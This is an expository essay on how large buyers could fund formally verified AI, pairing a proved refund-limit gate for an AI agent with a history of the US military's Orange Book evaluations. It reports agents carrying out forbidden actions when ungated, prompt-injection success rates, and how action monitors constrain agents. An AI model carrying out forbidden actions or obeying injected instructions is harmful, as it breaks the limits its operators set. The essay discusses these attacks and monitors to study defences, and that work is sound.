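# Enterprise and government procurement as a source of demand for verified AI

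## What verified AI is and how a buyer could create a market for it

Verified AI is an AI product that comes with a machine-checked mathematical proof of at least one stated property. The property may concern the AI model, the software around it, or the model's outputs. The proof comes from formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a system meets an exact written statement of what it must or must not do. A proof covers every case that the statement describes, including cases that nobody thought to test.

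Someone has to pay for the proofs that verified AI requires. The most likely buyers are large organisations with much to lose and their own technical staff, such as defence agencies, banks, big cloud customers and companies in regulated industries. The US military tried this with security software, starting in the 1970s. Whether such buyers could create a market for verified AI depends on how much of an AI product a proof can cover and how many sales it takes to pay for the proof.

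### A refund agent with a proved limit

Suppose an online retailer handles complaints with an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools. The agent can look up an order or issue a refund by producing a structured request, which ordinary software then carries out. The retailer wants no refund above $500. It could write that limit into the agent's instructions, but language models don't follow instructions reliably, and an attacker can hide new instructions in a message the model reads (prompt injection). So the retailer puts a gate between the model and the payment system. The gate is a short conventional program that checks each request and either passes it on or blocks it.

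The specification is the exact statement that the proof must establish. Here it could be that any request the gate passes is for at most $500. The proof checks each branch of the gate's program. If the program blocks the request, the statement holds because it only covers requests that pass. If the program passes the request, it has already checked that the amount is at most $500, so the statement holds. These are the only two branches, so the statement holds for every request the model could produce. A gate in real use would have more branches, such as for a missing amount or a sum in yen, and each would make the proof longer without changing its form.

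A proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, then goes through the argument. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, put a simple checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code, and point out that people need to understand only the checker, not the proof. The retailer therefore doesn't have to trust the supplier's mathematicians, or the AI that may have written the proof. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes language models as tireless but fallible producers of candidate proofs. Using them this way is safe as long as the checker works correctly, and it is also lowering the cost of proof.

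The retailer still has to trust the trusted base, which is everything the proof takes for granted. This includes the specification, and even a one-line specification can be wrong. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, sells a gate of this kind, with rules written in a language called Cedar. A page of its customer documentation, *Understanding Cedar policies*, works through nearly the same refund example. The requirement in English limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the code beneath it permits only amounts under $500. This mistake costs nobody any money, since it only blocks a refund of exactly $500, but a proof that the gate enforces the code would still succeed. The same is true of more serious mistakes. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* lists the specification as the one thing a checker cannot correct. *Spec2Weights* (2026), which concerns small networks written and certified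 from a specification, gives the example of an outdated tax schedule, which the procedure certifies as readily as the current one.

A specification can also be correct and still miss what the buyer meant. A $500 cap per refund allows ten refunds of $499. To cap the total, the rule has to refer to earlier payments, and AWS's *Temporal policies* explains how customers can write rules with running totals. But those totals cover a single session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so a new session starts the count at zero. "Never pays out above a limit" could mean per refund, per session or per customer per year. Only the retailer knows which it means, and it needs someone on its staff who can tell the formulas apart.

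The rest of the trusted base connects the verified software to the system around it. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a gate for agents in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check, and proved that its decisions always match the formal meaning of the policy. They note that this guarantee assumes people have reviewed the policy properly, the software that feeds facts to the gate reports them accurately, and every consequential action passes through the gate. If the refund agent can also issue store credit through a tool that bypasses the gate, the retailer can lose money even though the proof is valid.

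A buyer who hears that a product is "formally verified" should also ask which part, because the proof may cover a model of the program rather than the code that customers run. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports that AWS proved properties such as "forbid always overrides permit" for a 1,673-line model of Cedar written in Lean. Customers run a separate version, written in 15,693 lines of Rust. The team considered proving the Rust code correct but judged that the available tools were not yet good enough, so it compares the two versions on millions of random inputs. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, and the random testing exposed 21 more. For a product built this way, the trusted base includes the match between the model and the running code, which has been tested but not proved.

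### What a proof can cover today

The refund limit is easy to verify because it concerns a number in a request. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, says formal verification can address three things in AI: code that an AI has written, the scaffolding around a model, and measures to contain it. It adds that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Research since then has made a good deal of progress on those three applications but barely any on assurances about how frontier systems behave.

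Gates on an agent's actions have moved furthest towards being products. AWS made its gate generally available on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that engineers should treat the language model as an untrusted actor and keep the rules outside it. Customers can describe a rule in English, which a language model translates into Cedar. A mathematical analysis then checks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contradict one another. In one of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds below $100 to gold customers and another forbids them refunds below $500, which cancels the first. The analysis catches the contradiction but cannot determine whether $500 was the right figure.

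Sankar and colleagues tested such a gate on five models from the Chinese Qwen family in simulated retail, airline and telecom customer service, writing 45 rules for 43 tools. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without the gate and none with it, as the proof implies. On a separate benchmark of deliberate attacks, the gate cut the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9%. But it controls only actions, so attacks in customer service and travel that did harm through the text of the agent's reply still succeeded 30.2% of the time, compared with 41.0% without the gate.

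How much protection such a gate provides depends on its design. *NOMOS* (2026), another system that turns written policies into gates, takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent cannot unlock a transfer by asserting that the customer approved it. Its compiler also favors "block until confirmed" rules, which stop an action when a fact is missing, over "block if forbidden" rules, which silently let it through.

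Actions are easier to control than text, for a mathematical reason. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a model that could produce any string of characters. It proves that a filter can block every forbidden output while passing every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output is forbidden. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a rule about what a program will do when someone runs it or, in idealised form, a rule about what an instruction would lead its reader to do. For rules of the latter sort, any filter that stops every forbidden output must also stop infinitely many harmless ones. The theorem sets no minimum average error rate, so filters may still work well in ordinary use. But a monitor that sees every action and can stop each one can enforce a ban on named actions exactly. A purchasing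 condition should therefore require proof where the rule names an action, and a tolerated error rate, under stated conditions, where the rule concerns meaning or effect.

Companies sell an intermediate form of verification for text. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes a system called ARC, which uses a language model to translate a written policy and a statement into logic, then checks by formal reasoning whether the two agree. ARC exceeded 99% soundness in its developers' benchmarks, which means that it almost never approved a statement it should have rejected. According to *VERAFI* (2025), Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks put this approach into a commercial product. The logical step is exact, but the result depends on the language model translating correctly, which is why the developers report a measured percentage for the whole system. An insurer could reasonably use such a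 system to check whether a chatbot's answer about coverage agrees with the policy document, though the 99% figure does not prove that any particular answer does.

Proofs about neural networks themselves exist too, for narrow properties. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems in an annual contest for software that attempts such proofs. A typical problem asks whether an image classifier keeps its answer when every pixel changes by no more than a set amount. Others concern networks that predict power flows in an electricity grid, or the remaining life of an aircraft component, a problem that the manufacturer Collins Aerospace contributed. The networks range from about 100 parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns) to 138 million, though a network's inclusion means only that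 teams try to verify it. The difficulty depends on the type of network as well as its size. Transformers, the type behind today's language models, contain operations that are awkward to analyse, and the designers of the contest's two image transformers cut them down to fewer than 80,000 parameters each to make verification feasible. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

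For language models the results are narrower still. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a proof about one small mechanism, which closes quotation marks, in a model the size of GPT-2 (2019). The proof covers 1,280 listed prompts and required replacing parts of the network with programs that can be checked by hand. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that related lines of work also use small models. *BEAVER* (2025) computes guaranteed bounds on a language model's output distribution, settling every sequence of words whose probability exceeds a chosen tolerance. This counts against the view that sound verification of such models is infeasible, but a buyer would still have to state exactly which sequences count as harmful.

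Dalrymple and colleagues explain why that last step is hard. Their framework for "guaranteed safe" AI has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the refund gate, the world model is nearly trivial because the payment system pays the amount in the request. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, the world model would have to describe what readers do with the advice and what happens to them afterwards, and people disagree about edge cases of "harm". The framework ranks safety specifications from level 0 (none) to level 7 (everything that humans might want, in all contexts). A refund limit is about level 3, a hand-written rule for a limited property.

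Their suggestions for early use are similar to the refund gate: machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted area. Each specifies a forbidden event and a point where a device can stop it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification for agents, likewise reports real progress on monitors, but says that translating everyday language into formal rules and scaling proofs to larger systems are still open problems. Suppliers today could therefore sell a proof about the controls around a model, but not a proof that the model itself is safe.

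### How a buyer could pay for it

Sellers have little reason to supply even the proofs that are possible. Buyers cannot judge assurance, the grounds for believing that a product does what its maker claims, from a demonstration, because a proved gate and an unproved one block the same $5,000 refund. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes a general gap of this kind between what AI providers know and what investors, insurers and buyers can find out. A proof also takes time, so a rival who skips it can release first.

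A buyer can change this by paying more for the proved product. It can also make proof a procurement requirement, a condition that a product or supplier must meet before purchase. Tomei and colleagues point to the US military, which has an annual budget of $916 billion, as a buyer whose standards shape what suppliers build, and they warn that compliance costs can keep smaller firms out. A third option is for the buyer to pay for the evidence and let others reuse it. Proofs are unusually well suited to reuse because a second customer can run the checker at almost no cost, but that customer must accept the same specification and trusted base. For example, a bank with a $200 refund limit gains little from a proof for a $500 limit, unless the first buyer paid for a proof that holds for any limit.

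Whether any of this is enough depends on the seller's arithmetic. Let *n* be the number of sales, *m* the extra margin that assurance earns on each sale, *F* the cost of the first proof, *c* the cost of repairing the proof for a new release, and *k* the number of releases. The seller breaks even on assurance when

n × m ≥ F + k × c

In a hypothetical example, the first proof costs $10 million, upkeep costs $1 million per release, the product goes through five releases, and each customer pays an extra $100,000. The seller has to recover $15 million ($10 million + 5 × $1 million), which takes 150 sales.

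Buyers can change this sum in several ways. Paying more raises *m* directly. Refusing to buy without a proof also raises *m*, because a seller who has none loses the whole margin on the sale. If that margin is $500,000, 30 such customers are enough to cover the proof and its upkeep. A buyer who pays for the first proof removes *F*, and the seller then needs only 50 further sales to cover upkeep. AI companies change their products often, so upkeep deserves more attention than it usually gets. With 20 releases instead of five, the same seller would need 300 sales to cover both the first proof and upkeep, and a buyer who paid for only the first proof would cover a third of the total cost.

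A buyer who weighs only averages also has a limit. It will pay an extra *m* of at most the expected loss that the proof avoids, minus the cost of waiting for the proof and the value of any features that the proved product lacks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a retailer expects the proof to prevent $200,000 of losses, the delay costs it $50,000 and the missing features are worth $70,000. It will pay at most $80,000 extra. If every customer has that limit, the seller of the five-release product needs 188 sales instead of 150.

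The avoided loss is easy to overestimate. A well-tested gate without a proof would already stop most bad refunds, so the proof's benefit is only the additional loss it prevents. Lost features can also be expensive. In the attack benchmark that Sankar and colleagues used, the gate ran with read-only permission, and the agents' success at legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where those tasks rarely required changes to records, success stayed at about 75% while direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The strictness of the rules caused the loss of features, and a proof doesn't change that loss.

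Some buyers will pay more than the limit because they care about more than averages. Tomei and colleagues value an AI investment as its expected return minus a penalty, λ × σ, where σ measures how widely the outcomes vary and λ measures how much the buyer dislikes that variation. A proof that rules out one rare, ruinous event may reduce σ a great deal even if it barely changes the expected loss. A bank whose agent can move $50 million in one transfer may pay well over the expected loss for such a proof, though a retailer with thousands of small refunds has little use for it.

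## The US military writes proof into its purchasing criteria, 1967 to 1985

The US military began to ask for mathematical proof of security because people had started to share computers. Until the 1960s a computer ran one job at a time, and the armed forces could protect secrets by locking the machine in a vault. Time-sharing let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals. This made better use of expensive hardware but also put secret files in the same memory as programs run by users without security clearances.

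Some military users wanted people with different clearances to share a computer. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* describes two such users in the Air Force. The Military Airlift Command ran a largely unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally had to classify a mission, and by 1970 it wanted to plan those missions on mainframes that uncleared people also used. The Air Force Data Services Center, in the Pentagon, wanted programmers with Secret clearances to build models that analysts would then run on Top Secret data. The alternatives were to use separate computers or to clear everyone who used the shared one.

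At a conference in 1967, Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency said that a military computer has to treat its users' programs as hostile, so its operating system must prevent unauthorized reading as well as accidental overwriting. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports that Peters thought a properly designed system would probably cost at most 10% more than a minimally acceptable one, which proved far too optimistic.

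Later that year the Pentagon's Defense Science Board set up a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. A contractor had proposed selling commercial customers time on a mainframe that it used for a classified aircraft project, and the Pentagon had realised that it had no policy on this. Ware's task force reported in February 1970. It concluded that current technology could not provide a secure system open to users without security clearance, and that buyers should not expect ordinary commercial software to have the necessary controls. Operating systems were also too large for anyone to test under every possible set of conditions. The report was confidential, and Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that this kept its findings from spreading widely.

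Major Roger Schell of the Air Force thought that Ware's group had listed problems and offered almost no solutions. In 1972 he commissioned a second study from a panel led by the consultant James Anderson. The panel estimated that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because it had no computers that people with different clearances could safely share, and it proposed an $8 million research programme. It also reported that every attempt by "tiger teams" of friendly attackers to break into an existing system had succeeded.

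The $100 million was the cost of working inefficiently, not of what spies might steal. A secure shared computer would have paid for itself even if nobody attacked it, and that is much easier to justify to a budget office than reducing some small risk. The figure deserves some caution because the panel used it to justify its own programme. But even if it was ten times too high, the research would have cost less than one year's losses.

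### The reference monitor and a rule to prove

Anderson's panel wanted to build security around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The gate that checks the refund agent's requests is a modern example. The panel set three conditions for the part of a system that does this job, and Schaefer quotes its reasons:

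- It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter the mechanism can switch off the protection.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same conditions.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that the checks work in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

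The size condition made proof a realistic option. Nobody could verify a whole operating system, but Schell proposed moving the security functions into a "security kernel" beneath it, so that mistakes in the rest of the system would not endanger secrets. A demonstration kernel that the Air Force commissioned had only about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions. Later kernels were much larger, and Schaefer considers the emphasis on smallness a misconception, because a short program can still be hard to understand. Some companies limited the length of their programmers' modules and ended up with tangled chains of short modules calling one another. When Schaefer and colleagues later drafted the government's criteria, they asked for "sufficiently simple organization and complexity" instead of small size.

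A proof also needs a specification. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, wrote the most influential one with Air Force money between 1972 and 1976. One of its main rules, "no read up", stops a user with a Secret clearance from reading a Top Secret file. Another, "no write down", stops a program that can read Secret data from writing to an unclassified file. Employers trust people who handle paper documents to follow the second rule without having it spelled out, but they can't trust programs this way, because a cleared user may run a Trojan horse, a program that does something useful while secretly copying files. Under "no write down", the Trojan horse can still read the secret but cannot put it anywhere an uncleared person could look.

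Bell and LaPadula also proved that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and every operation it permits leads from one secure state to another. This greatly reduced the work of verification, because a verifier had to check each kind of operation only once instead of every possible sequence of operations.

Some programs in real systems had to break the "no write down" rule. The program that runs a shared printer, for example, has to read Top Secret documents and also write to the queue for unclassified ones. Designers had to exempt such programs and then show separately that they were trustworthy. MacKenzie and Pottinger also explain how information can leak even when every program obeys both rules. Suppose a Top Secret program and an uncleared one can both open the same unclassified file, and the system blocks writing to the file while any program is reading it. The Top Secret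 program can signal a 1 by reading the file and a 0 by leaving it alone, and the uncleared program receives the signal by trying to write. Designers found that they could slow such "covert channels" but not remove them all.

### Autodin II: a contract for an undefined proof

The Pentagon put formal verification into a large contract while research on it was still at an early stage. The contract was for Autodin II, a network meant to carry data of several classifications. One group of bidders included Bolt, Beranek and Newman, the main contractor for the Arpanet (a forerunner of the internet), and essentially proposed a similar network with encryption added. The other group, led by Western Union, proposed a security kernel and formal verification, and won the contract in late 1976.

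The request for proposals had not adequately defined "kernel" or stated what the formal specification and verification had to include. The parties ended up in court over the meaning of "formal specification". MacKenzie and Pottinger count this among several problems that made it hard to get the network's security certified. The network was eventually certified, but by then it was two and a half years late, and there were doubts about its cost and whether it would survive an attack. In 1982 the Pentagon cancelled it and revived the encryption-based alternative.

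The project also had internal problems. The System Development Corporation, one of Western Union's partners, first gave formal specifications to ordinary programmers, who could not understand them. It then had skilled mathematicians write the specification while a separate team wrote the code. The programmers finished first and departed from the agreed design without updating it, so the mathematicians derived their specification from the code, too late to do much to improve the design.

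Autodin II suggests that a buyer has to define the proof it is paying for. A contract today for a "formally verified AI agent" could lead to the same kind of dispute if it didn't specify which property had to be proved and for which component. The case is weak evidence that proof was impossible, since the network was certified and the Pentagon had other reasons to cancel it.

### From ordering secure systems to grading commercial products

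The Air Force's own research programme had already faltered. Schell had arranged for Honeywell, MIT and MITRE to rebuild Multics, an operating system designed with security in mind, around a kernel. Some senior Air Force officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and the funding collapsed in 1976. But industry had little reason to solve the security problem, because it designed products for a broad market and treated the government's wishes as one consideration among many. Lipner, who served on Anderson's panel, finds it surprising that the panel's report did not discuss the commercial computer industry. The panel had assumed that once the research was done, the government would publish its requirements and suppliers would build to them.

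Stephen Walker, who moved from the Pentagon's research agency to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978, led the change to a strategy in which manufacturers would build security into the products they sold to everyone and a government body would evaluate the results. The NSA had traditionally written a contract, cleared the supplier's staff and dictated the design. Lipner found no definite explanation, in the records or in Walker's own oral history, of what convinced Walker to abandon that approach.

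Evaluation was "more popular—or at least less unpopular" with vendors, in Lipner's words, than building to a government specification. It would still constrain what they could sell, but it was less intrusive, and they could offer the same product to all their customers. In the break-even condition, this could increase the number of sales over which a vendor spread the cost of assurance. The change also moved risk to the vendor. Under a contract like Autodin II, the government paid for the proof, but a vendor who submitted a commercial product for evaluation had to pay for the proof before knowing whether enough customers would buy the product.

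Walker proposed putting the evaluators in the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. At a meeting in August 1980, the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, threatened to go to the president to stop the plan, then offered to house the evaluators at the NSA instead. The Computer Security Center opened there in January 1981, with Schell as its deputy director.

A vendor could consult the center confidentially while designing a product, with no obligation to finish it. Once the product was complete, the vendor could request a formal evaluation and hand over the source code and design documents. The center then published a report and added the product and its rating to an Evaluated Products List. For the highest rating, testing took three to six months, and the evaluators had to devise at least 25 attacks of their own. The official responsible for each installation still had to approve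 a rated product before anyone could put secrets on it there.

### The Orange Book's classes

The center published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* in August 1983, after drafts that began in May 1982. Most people called them the Orange Book, after the colour of the cover. The criteria were meant to guide manufacturers, give users a way to assess systems and supply wording for purchasing specifications. In December 1985 the Department of Defense (1985) reissued them as a standard that all its components had to use.

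The seven classes run from D to A1, and each includes the requirements of the classes below it.

| Class | Main addition to the product | Main evidence about its design |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; for products that fail the higher classes | None |
| C1 | Users can protect their files from one another | Tests and basic documentation |
| C2 | Individual accountability, with a log of security events | Tests and basic documentation |
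| B1 | Security labels, with access rules that users cannot override | A statement of the security policy, which may be informal |
| B2 | The rules cover every user, program and resource; developers search for covert channels | A formal model of the policy, proved consistent with its axioms |
| B3 | The security mechanism meets the reference monitor's three conditions | A convincing argument that the written design agrees with the model |
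| A1 | No new security features | A formal specification of the design, verified against the model |

In the C classes, users decide who may see their files. From B1 upwards, the system also enforces rules based on users' clearances and files' classifications, as Bell and LaPadula had proposed, and users cannot waive them. Most existing commercial products had no such rules. The center expected vendors to start at C2, use B1 as "training wheels" and then move up as demand grew.

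B3 and A1 products have the same security features. A1 added stricter control over changes and delivery, but a customer who chose it was paying almost entirely for assurance. The difference in demand between the two classes was therefore an unusually clear measure of what proof was worth to buyers.

The Department of Defense recognised that its own purchases might not be enough to motivate manufacturers. It wrote that the necessary consensus would be lacking as long as many people saw trusted systems as meeting only national security needs. The strategy therefore relied on purchases by banks and other customers who were not obliged to buy evaluated products.

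### What A1 required, and what it left out

An A1 product came with three descriptions of the same security mechanism. The policy model stated the rules, such as "no read up". The formal top-level specification stated in mathematical language what each of the mechanism's operations did. The code was what the computer ran. The Department of Defense required a different kind of evidence for each link between them:

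- The vendor had to prove that the policy model was consistent with its axioms and sufficient to support the security policy.
- It had to show that the specification was consistent with the model, using formal techniques where verification tools existed and informal ones elsewhere.
- It had to show only informally that the code, and any hardware involved, was consistent with the specification. People could match the two by hand.

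Vendors also had to use formal methods to look for covert channels, and to justify any that remained.

Suppose the specification lets a "read" operation succeed only if the user's clearance is at least as high as the file's classification. The vendor can prove that this operation obeys "no read up". If a programmer then reverses the comparison in the code, the proof is still valid, but the product gives Top Secret files to uncleared users. Testing or a careful reader would probably catch such an obvious mistake, but might miss a subtler one. AWS's Cedar has the same gap between the proved model and the running code.

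Developers also had to use one of three verification systems that the center had endorsed. In 1989, the National Computer Security Center's *Guidelines for Formal Verification Systems* set rules for companies that made such tools. To have a tool endorsed, its makers had to convert it to run on the center's Multics computer, just as the rest of the world was moving to stand-alone machines. Endorsed tools also became subject to export controls. Walker complained that these requirements used up everyone's energy without advancing the technology.

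Early plans for the criteria called for more proof than the final version required. In 1979 Grace Nibaldi of MITRE sketched a scale whose second-highest level required proof about the source code. The highest level extended the analysis to the machine instructions produced from that code. Drafts of the Orange Book kept a class A2, "Verified Implementation", which required proof down to the source code and development by staff with security clearances. The final version replaced this class with a speculative section on what might lie "beyond class (A1)". Many people expected the center to add A2 eventually, but it never did.

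The obstacle was the amount of skilled labour that verification required. The Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of over 4,000 lines, was one of the few early verification projects that anyone finished. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite an estimate, based on that project, that highly trained specialists had verified perhaps two to six lines per working day. There were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. SCOMP, the Honeywell system that later became the first to earn an A1 rating, had about 20,000 lines of security-critical code. At that rate, one specialist working 250 days a year would have needed between 13 and 40 years to verify it. A determined buyer could perhaps have paid for one such proof, but the Pentagon wanted many commercial products, each with regular new versions.

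Research projects had similar trouble. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35% to 40% of a kernel for the Unix operating system but never finished the rest. SRI International, a research institute, started work on a "Provably Secure Operating System" (PSOS) in 1973 and produced a 400-page specification. By 1980 its researchers suggested that "PSOS" might stand for "potentially secure operating system".

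### The dispute over design proof

Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had created the theorem prover used in SRI's early work, thought that A1 set the wrong requirement. In 1985 they wrote that a program with a verified design deserves no trust until someone has shown that the running program implements that design. They especially distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code while an unrelated team wrote the specification and checked it for security. The government was funding several such projects, and Boyer and Moore called the practice a "travesty of mathematical proof". Its defenders had replied that it at least gave the government better documentation.

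MacKenzie and Pottinger also report the opposing view of Peter Neumann of SRI. He considered it unrealistic to prove everything from the hardware up to the application, because the vendor would be three or four versions ahead by the time the evaluation ended. He also considered code proofs "absolutely irrelevant if the specifications were wrong". He thought the greatest benefit came from trying to prove that a design was secure and discovering its flaws early enough to fix them.

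Boyer and Moore were right about what an A1 rating established. The separation they objected to had already damaged Autodin II, and MacKenzie and Pottinger also find it in the early A1 projects. But Boyer and Moore's standard would have left buyers with almost nothing to buy in 1985. Neumann's argument works only if the people doing the proof can still change the design, which they cannot do if the code is finished before the proof. Four decades later, Cedar gave some support to both sides, because its proofs and the tests of its running code both exposed bugs.

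Neumann's point about versions matters more for a market, because proving the code as well as the design would have raised the cost of both the first proof and its repair after every release. A vendor whose proof covered only the design could change the code without redoing the proof, as long as the design stayed the same.

### How a class became a contract

The Orange Book gave purchasing officials the definitions that Autodin II had lacked, but they could not simply order an A1 system. *A Guide to Procurement of Single and Connected Systems* (Johnson, 1994), a draft manual for officials who wrote security requirements, describes the procedure. The official responsible for approving the system first compared the sensitivity of its data with the clearances of its users. A wider gap meant a higher risk, and the risk determined which Orange Book class the system had to meet. The official writing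 the request for proposals then copied the requirements for that class into it word for word, without naming the class.

Competition law made this roundabout method necessary. The Evaluated Products List was short, and the government controlled which products were added, so requiring a listed product would have discriminated against other vendors. Even writing "a B2 system is required" was forbidden, because it implied that the product had to come from the list.

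For an A1 system, the request repeated the paragraph on design specification and verification and listed the documents the contractor had to deliver. These included three that a B3 contract would also have required: the formal policy model, a description of the design in ordinary language and a verification report. The only design document that A1 added was the formal top-level specification. Some of the copied phrases were vague. Johnson warned that bidders and officials could disagree about what the phrase on flaws left after testing, "reasonable confidence that few remain", meant, and advised them to settle such questions before signing.

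The procedure gave vendors less reason to have their products evaluated, because an evaluated product still had to compete with products whose vendors had only promised to meet the same requirements. Johnson notes that officials comparing bids normally gave considerable weight to a listed product's lower risk and cost, but they did not require a listing. Officials also had little freedom to adapt the requirements. If they removed one, nobody could certify the system at the intended level, and if they added one, they might rule out every listed product.

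A purchasing agency did not necessarily have a right to the specifications and proofs that a vendor had given the NSA for an evaluation. If the agency needed those documents to approve its own installation, it had to order them in the contract, even when the NSA already had identical ones.

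## What the Orange Book's demand produced, 1985 to 1999

The Orange Book led to far fewer verified products than its drafters had expected. Most rated products stayed below B2, the level where the center thought the interesting work began. The center completed 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998, according to Lipner's yearly figures, and only four were at A1, the class that required a verified design.

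*Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a 1991 study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, gives the NSA's count for October 1990, seven years after the criteria came out. The table shows it alongside Lipner's totals.

| Class | Ratings by October 1990 | Evaluations, 1984 to 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 1 |
| C2 | 13 | 32 |
| B1 | 3 | 28 |
| B2 | 2 | 6 |
| B3 | 0 | 5 |
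| A1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 76 |

The 76 evaluations cover fewer than 76 products because the center re-evaluated some products when new versions came out. Lipner warns that these repeats exaggerate the growth at B1. By his account, vendors had stopped starting new systems for B2 and above, so the last column doesn't show a late recovery in those classes, even though 12 of their 15 evaluations came after October 1990. Two of those 12 were for Secure Xenix, which IBM built to the B2 standard in the mid-1980s and then gave to Stephen Walker's consulting company instead of continuing to market it.

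Vendors also rarely moved their products to higher classes, though the center had expected them to. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, charted government security evaluations from 1984 to 2006 and found that very few products ever changed assurance level.

### Three systems built for A1

Honeywell's SCOMP began as a secure front end for the Multics project that collapsed in 1976, and in 1985 it became the first system to receive an A1 rating. The verification tools were slow and could not fully process a complex specification, so the developers did much of the analysis by hand. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even.

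When Honeywell decided to rework SCOMP for newer hardware, it asked its marketing staff how much larger the market would be with an A1 rating than with a B3 rating. They said 5% at most, so Honeywell stopped the formal verification work and aimed for B3. The 5% is a fairly direct estimate of how much proof added to demand, because the two ratings required the same features. If the new version had sold no better than the old one, 5% would have meant one or two extra machines. The figure is one company's forecast, recalled in a 1993 interview, but Honeywell had the most experience selling an A1 system.

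Digital Equipment Corporation, a large computer maker, conceived a security kernel for its VAX machines in 1981. A prototype was running by 1984, but full field tests at outside sites did not begin until late 1989. By then the kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements. The team never finished its formal specification, which would have been more than 12,000 lines long. The field tests went well and the developers believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating, but Digital cancelled it in 1990.

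The market had changed during those eight years. The kernel ran on a VAX model that was slow and expensive compared with Digital's newer ones. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the usual way to connect computers in a building, and potential customers complained. The kernel was also designed for time-sharing, while customers were switching to workstations. Digital had plans to address all of these problems but did not expect sales to cover the cost of the work.

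Lipner, the manager who cancelled the kernel, later wrote the history that supplies the evaluation counts. The abstract of *Oral history interview with Steven B. Lipner* (2012) describes him as a leader of Digital's A1 effort. He told MacKenzie and Pottinger that cancelling was a better business decision than "living with an unprofitable offering". Some of the developers thought there were enough potential users, and since Digital never put the kernel on sale, nobody can know who was right. Lipner's view that the market was too small is partly a defence of his decision. But SCOMP's sales, in which he had no part, also suggest that the market was too small.

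Blacker, a set of devices to secure the Pentagon's Defense Data Network, received an A1 rating. The System Development Corporation developed it, after its mathematicians and programmers had worked badly together on Autodin II. This time the company taught the programmers the formal notation and had the mathematicians check the design documents and the code, which exposed problems early. The team still had to write and prove each specification about three times before it had the right level of detail. The proof left out Blacker's encryption functions because the developers judged that proving those as well was beyond the state of the art.

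Development of Blacker began in 1984, and it received its rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. MDWiki's *Blacker (security)* says the first devices were deployed in the late 1980s, which would mean the Pentagon was using them before they were rated. Blacker could survive such a long evaluation because it was a Pentagon project for a Pentagon network. Digital, however, had to sell on the open market, where customers could buy something newer.

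### Why so few customers paid for proof

Vendors complained about how long evaluation took. In 1990 the center was completing about five evaluations a year. Many of its evaluators had little experience developing or analysing complex systems, and one staff member told the National Academies' committee, "We don't speed things up." Vendors took three to six years to develop and release a product, and evaluation came late in that cycle, so a rating often arrived after newer technology had replaced the product. The committee also thought that the first vendor to offer a secure product could charge extra for only a year or two before customers expected the same from everyone. The extra margin a vendor needed to break even on evaluation could therefore disappear before it sold any rated products.

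Slow evaluation does not explain SCOMP's low sales, though. Honeywell's SCOMP received its A1 rating six years before Blacker did, and customers still bought fewer than 30. The VAX kernel went out of date during development, before anyone could have rated it. Faster evaluation would have helped vendors who already had customers waiting, but it could not have created demand.

Vendors also complained that evaluators kept reinterpreting the criteria. A 1982 draft had listed IBM's RACF, a program that controls access to files on mainframes, as a likely C2 product. In 1984 RACF earned only C1, apparently because it did not guarantee that a new file would be free of data from a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the system too much. Lipner considers the requirement clear from the text, and a competing product, ACF2, met it at about the same time.

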